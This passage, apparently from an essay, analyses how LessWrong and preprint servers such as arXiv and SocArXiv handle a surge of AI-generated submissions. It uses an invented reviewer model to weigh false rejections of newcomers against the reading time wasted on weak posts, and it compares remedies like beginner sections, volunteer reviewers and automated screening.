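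The reviewer can restore an even split only by raising the bar for acceptance. Suppose the reviewer scores each submission and accepts those above the bar. Scores for good and bad submissions follow normal distributions of the same width, but good submissions have a higher average score. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time on both kinds, the averages are 1.68 standard deviations apart and the bar starts halfway between them.

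The bar must rise to 2.27 standard deviations above the average bad submission for equal numbers of good and bad posts to get through. A bar that high keeps out all but 1.2% of the bad submissions, but it also keeps out 72% of the good ones.

| | 100 submissions, original bar | 1,000 submissions, original bar | 1,000 submissions, raised bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good posts published | 16 | 32 | 11 |
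| Good posts refused | 4 | 8 | 29 |
| Bad posts published | 16 | 192 | 11 |
| Review time at five minutes each | 8 hours | 83 hours | 83 hours |
| Review time per good post published | 31 minutes | 2.6 hours | 7.5 hours |

Twice as many good newcomers apply after the surge, but fewer are published. A good newcomer's chance of acceptance falls from 80% to 28%, even though their posts are no worse and the reviewer is no less careful.

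Raising the standard also doesn't save the reviewer time, because someone still has to look at all 1,000 submissions. A reviewer who cuts the time spent on each from five minutes to one will probably make more mistakes, which would bring the chance below 28%.

An even split is an arbitrary target. Readers also see posts from approved users, and if there are 500 of those a month, they might barely notice 30 weak ones from newcomers. Setting a limit on weak posts is closer to Bloom's own reasoning, which was about how much bad material the site could absorb. If the moderators accept 30 weak posts, the same reviewer can publish 17 good newcomer posts but would refuse another 23 good ones, so a good newcomer would still have less than an even chance of being published.

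### What weak posts cost readers

Readers can close a post once they realize it's bad. If the post is AI-generated, they may get through clear headings, a sensible introduction and several thousand words before they reach the missing step in the argument.

In 2026, a daily reader of the EA Forum complained that their page of new posts often had 15 to 20 entries, many from accounts created that day, with long, vague titles. They wanted to read genuine newcomers and perhaps upvote them, but when they opened a long, complicated post by a new user, it was usually fully AI-generated. Even reading the titles tired them and made them want to leave. The forum already labelled many of these posts as AI-generated, but the label didn't appear on the page where the reader chose what to open.

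Some people thought the complaint was unfair. One said they worked more than 60 hours a week and wrote slowly, so they could either develop an idea with a chatbot or not post at all. They wanted people to judge posts on their merits and felt increasingly alienated from a community they had belonged to for years. Another argued that karma would solve the problem, because few people will upvote a post that is hard to assess, so few others will see it.

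The karma argument leaves out the readers who cast the first votes. Someone has to open new posts while they still have a single upvote, and the reader who complained was one of the few doing so. If these readers give up, good posts by newcomers will go unnoticed along with the generated ones.

For a rough estimate of the reading time in the invented example, suppose 50 people each spend three minutes on every bad post before giving up. That is 2.5 hours per post, or 480 hours for the 192 bad posts at the original bar. Raising the bar reduces the total to about 28 hours but loses 21 good posts, so it is worthwhile only if a good newcomer post is worth less than about 22 hours of other people's time. Many useful posts are probably worth less than that, but a few are worth far more. Downvotes would also reduce the 480 hours somewhat, because later readers would know what to skip.

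Experienced readers can also stop reading posts or replying to them. In 2023 one LessWrong user had already hidden every post tagged "AI" from their list. Another said they didn't reply to most posts, mainly because they couldn't count on an interesting conversation. They thought they would comment more if the bar for joining were much higher. Losing such readers hurts a beginner who posts to get feedback more than losing karma does.

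Physicists describe something similar on arXiv, the main site for preprints (papers shared before or without journal review). In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit (2026) asked whether AI was already flooding theoretical physics. A physicist replied that he hadn't noticed more papers in his field but had noticed far fewer interesting ones, and that his journal club was struggling to find anything to discuss.

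A researcher who collects obviously AI-generated papers in his narrow specialty saw them increase from one a month to one a week during 2025. The papers explained more and more coherently why their idea was important, but the logic was missing at the step that was supposed to justify it. When he was a student, senior people told him to check arXiv every day, but some senior people now tell him they no longer read it at all. He expects discussion to move to private channels.

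Much of the case for the Alignment Forum was that it moved alignment research out of private conversations. Enough weak posts could drive researchers back to those conversations, which beginners without contacts can't join.

### What false rejections cost

The best-known evidence that strict review can damage a site comes from Wikipedia. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Halfaker and colleagues studied why the English edition had been losing active editors since 2007. They rated samples of newcomers' early edits by hand. The share of newcomers making a sincere effort had stayed roughly steady since about 2006, but established editors were undoing more of their work. Newcomers whose edits were undone were less likely to stay.

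As Wikipedia grew very quickly, its editors built automated and semi-automated tools to deal with vandalism. These tools also let them reject clumsy but well-meant edits in seconds. Halfaker and colleagues concluded that Wikipedia stopped growing partly because of the measures it had adopted to manage its growth.

The study is observational, so it can't rule out that some of the rejected newcomers would have left anyway. LessWrong also differs from Wikipedia, where rejections rose while the mix of newcomers stayed about the same. The mix on LessWrong has clearly become worse, which would justify more rejections even if the moderators' standards hadn't changed. An encyclopedia with millions of articles also needs more volunteers than a forum does.

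LessWrong's moderators have made rejection quicker with standard reasons, template messages and automatic checks. They designed much of this for people who submit AI-generated text, but a sincere beginner with a weak post gets the same treatment.

The harm from a false rejection depends on who is rejected. Lightcone Infrastructure expects most of LessWrong's influence to come from a very small number of important decision-makers learning something crucial there. If most of its influence also depends on a few authors, losing one exceptional newcomer could be worse than wasting hundreds of hours of readers' time. Exceptional work should be easier to recognise, though, and in the bell-curve example the highest-scoring submissions pass even the raised bar. The raised bar mostly keeps out people whose posts are decent but unremarkable, as beginners' practice posts usually are.

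Rejection isn't final, and some authors will try again or post elsewhere. Anyone can also search the public list of rejections for good posts that were turned down by mistake, as Bloom hoped people would. In the example, one in 17 rejected posts is good with the original 100 submissions, and one in 34 is good after the surge and the higher bar. At five minutes per post, a volunteer would then need nearly three hours to find each good one, so few people are likely to do it for long.

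### How preprint servers have responded

Preprint servers also rely on a few moderators to check many submissions. In November 2025, SocArXiv, which hosts social science papers, stopped accepting most new papers about AI. It made exceptions for peer-reviewed papers and, case by case, for empirical studies of AI in society. Cohen, the server's director, says the pause lasted about three months and was meant to relieve moderators while the team wrote a policy.

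A topic ban saves moderators time because they can apply it after reading the title, without judging the paper's quality. AI is LessWrong's largest subject, so a similar ban there would turn away the new researchers who post there for practice.

Under SocArXiv's new policy, human moderators make the decisions. Cohen says they won't defer to automated systems or join a technological arms race, and he doesn't promise that their decisions will be perfectly consistent. He is happy for authors to take AI-generated work to other sites that accept it.

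arXiv is much larger and has tightened its rules several times. The changes affect different people:

| Date | Change at arXiv | Who is most affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer science reviews and opinion papers need prior peer review | People summarising or arguing instead of reporting results |
| January 2026 | First-time authors need an endorsement from an established one | People without contacts |
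| May 2026 | One-year ban for submitting unchecked generated text with errors | Careless users of language models |
| October 2026 | Two new submissions per author each month | People who submit a great deal |

arXiv announced its computer science rule in *Attention Authors* (2025) because it was receiving "hundreds of review articles" a month, according to the technology site 404 Media. arXiv said that language models had made papers without new results especially quick to write. A beginner's first alignment post is often a summary or an opinion, so this rule closes off arXiv as an alternative to LessWrong.

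Before January 2026, an email address from a reputable research institution was enough for a first submission (Library Learning Space, 2026). Now an established author in the same field has to vouch for the newcomer. Endorsement moves part of the checking to people who may already know the author. On LessWrong, requiring endorsement would favour graduates of training programmes over people working alone, who most need a public forum.

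arXiv's one-year ban targets obvious signs of AI content, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks left in the text. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that after the ban, arXiv will take an author's work only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. This strongly deters a researcher with a career to protect, but a similar rule would probably do little to deter a stranger on a forum who planned to post only once.

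Boboris (2026) explains the October limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. The 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five submissions. She calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Rejected papers count towards arXiv's per-author limit because they also take up moderators' time, according to the Russian news site The Insider. A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If so, limiting how many papers each author can submit should help.

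A cap on posts per person would do little to shorten LessWrong's review queue, because the queue comes from many new people who each submit one or two things. LessWrong's rate limits also already restrict how much new accounts can post.

Counting only rejections understates moderators' work. At arXiv, the number of papers held for closer review has risen even faster than the rejection rate, according to CERN Courier. Doubtful cases take longer to judge than obvious ones, which matches Arnold's experience with AI-generated research posts.

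Submission counts can also be misleading. Woit first found that the number of theoretical physics papers on arXiv had nearly doubled in a year. A commenter noticed that the search dated papers by their latest revision, which inflated the current month's count. The increase was about 13% when papers were counted by original submission date. Anyone measuring LessWrong's growth should check for similar errors, such as counting one author's repeated attempts as several newcomers.

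### Proposed remedies

#### A separate place for beginners

In 2023 one user suggested a "Newbie Garden" on LessWrong, where new people could contribute on the understanding that the community didn't necessarily endorse their ideas. Another wondered about a parallel site with looser rules than LessWrong, as the Alignment Forum has stricter ones.

In early 2026, a commenter proposed that LessWrong set a very high bar for visibility on the main site and a lower one for a separate student channel. The site had sometimes accepted student-level work because feedback motivates students and helps them improve. The commenter argued that AI-generated posts may soon match or exceed that level, so a single minimum standard can't separate them from student work, and that nobody learns anything when readers correct a generated post.

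A newcomer section with a lower bar would also attract AI-generated posts, so moderators would still have to decide who the real students were. The section would also need experienced readers. LessWrong's threads for basic AI questions had a similar purpose and lasted only about a year. A section might work if ten researchers each promised to answer two posts a month, but those 20 answers would limit its size.

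Bloom had opposed sending weaker newcomers to shortform. He also wasn't keen on major new sections, though he was open to a small one for introductory AI content.

Another suggestion was a second tier on the Alignment Forum, for alignment posts good enough for LessWrong but not for the forum's main list. Readers with no interest in alignment would see less of it on LessWrong, and beginners would have a more professional-looking place for their work. Current members wouldn't lose anything if the forum labelled the second tier clearly and put it lower on the page. The person who suggested it said they hadn't thought it through very carefully.

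It would probably suit beginners who already write acceptable posts. Their work would be more visible to the readers they most want, and academics might be less reluctant to post there than on a rationality site. But it wouldn't reduce the number of submissions moderators have to check, and a more prestigious site could attract more of them.

People have also suggested a separate site for messages from supposedly awakened AIs, partly so that researchers could study them in one place. Arnold thought the people posting there would reinforce one another's misunderstandings. He is probably right, and this is a risk for any section whose members mostly read each other.

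#### Entry tests

Several people wanted newcomers to prove they had done some reading. One proposed an online quiz that would draw ten questions from several hundred and record each person's time and number of attempts. Another was building a test of the Sequences with a language model, though they doubted a test could measure this well. A third expected that test to identify who could talk as if they had understood the essays, and suggested a game that would be hard to win without the skills the essays teach.

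An unsupervised quiz is now nearly useless as a filter, whatever its merits in 2023, because a chatbot can answer it in seconds. It would mostly inconvenience people who answered it honestly. It might also test the wrong thing. One user found it strange to require familiarity with the Sequences from someone posting about interpretability, and a strong machine learning researcher could easily fail the quiz.

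A live conversation would be harder to fake. But if each one took 15 minutes, talking to 1,000 newcomers would take 250 hours, three times as long as reading their submissions.

#### More reviewers

Another idea is to let experienced users approve newcomers' work. One person volunteered to help with new comments, though not to become a full moderator. They suggested that the site record who approved what, and withdraw approval rights from anyone who let too many bad comments through. Another person pointed to Stack Overflow, which gives users more powers as their scores rise.

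At five minutes per submission, 20 volunteers could review the 1,000 submissions in about four hours each. They could also make the decisions more accurate if two people scored each submission independently and the site used the average. With an even split between good and bad, about 27 good posts would get through instead of 11, and the number refused would fall from 29 to 13. The review time would double to 167 hours, or a little over eight hours per volunteer. The site could avoid much of the extra time by asking for a second opinion only on doubtful cases.

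The gain from having two reviewers depends on them making different mistakes. Two long-standing users may both overlook the value of an unfamiliar method, as a moderator conceded the team might have done with interpretability. So pairing people with different backgrounds would help.

Bloom, a moderator, replied in 2023 that he had various concerns about sharing moderation work with volunteers. He thought many things go better when one person or a few people can decide, provided that others can see what they are doing. Volunteers would also need training and someone to settle disagreements. Still, of all these proposals, sharing the work does the most for good newcomers, and LessWrong could try it for a month on comments alone.

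Some commenters preferred to ask readers to downvote more. This needs no new tools, but weak posts still reach readers, who then have to check them.

#### Automated screening

LessWrong already uses software to detect generated text. In the invented example, suppose it could remove 800 of the 960 bad submissions without removing any good ones. The reviewer would have 200 left, of which 40 were good. At the original bar, 32 good posts and 32 bad ones would get through, and only eight good posts would be refused. The review would take 17 hours instead of 83.

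No real filter is that good. If it also removed a tenth of the good submissions, four more newcomers would be rejected before anyone read their posts. The remaining bad posts would also be harder to judge than the ones it caught, so the reviewer's 80% would probably fall. Even so, a fairly poor filter could save more good posts than the raised bar, which rejects 29 of them.

A detector can only estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a post. In early 2026 a LessWrong commenter argued that the site needed a measure of quality instead, and included a version of the same comment written by Claude to show how much time using it would have saved. Arnold found the human version more interesting because the generated one skipped the difficult part of the problem. After rereading the generated version closely, the commenter agreed and decided that detecting generated text was, for now, a reasonable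 substitute for measuring quality.

Software that judged quality directly would have to recognise a good idea in awkward prose. Mills writes that chatbots praise nearly anything coherent. If the software had the same weakness, it would favour the most polished submissions, many of which would be AI-generated.

Readers may come to rely on AI tools to choose which posts to read. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says nobody can look through all the new papers each day without AI tools to pick out the best, according to the Polish news report *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (RMF24). A LessWrong reader could use a similar tool to find newcomers' posts about one narrow question. A beginner who stated that question in the title would then have a better chance of reaching someone who could answer it.
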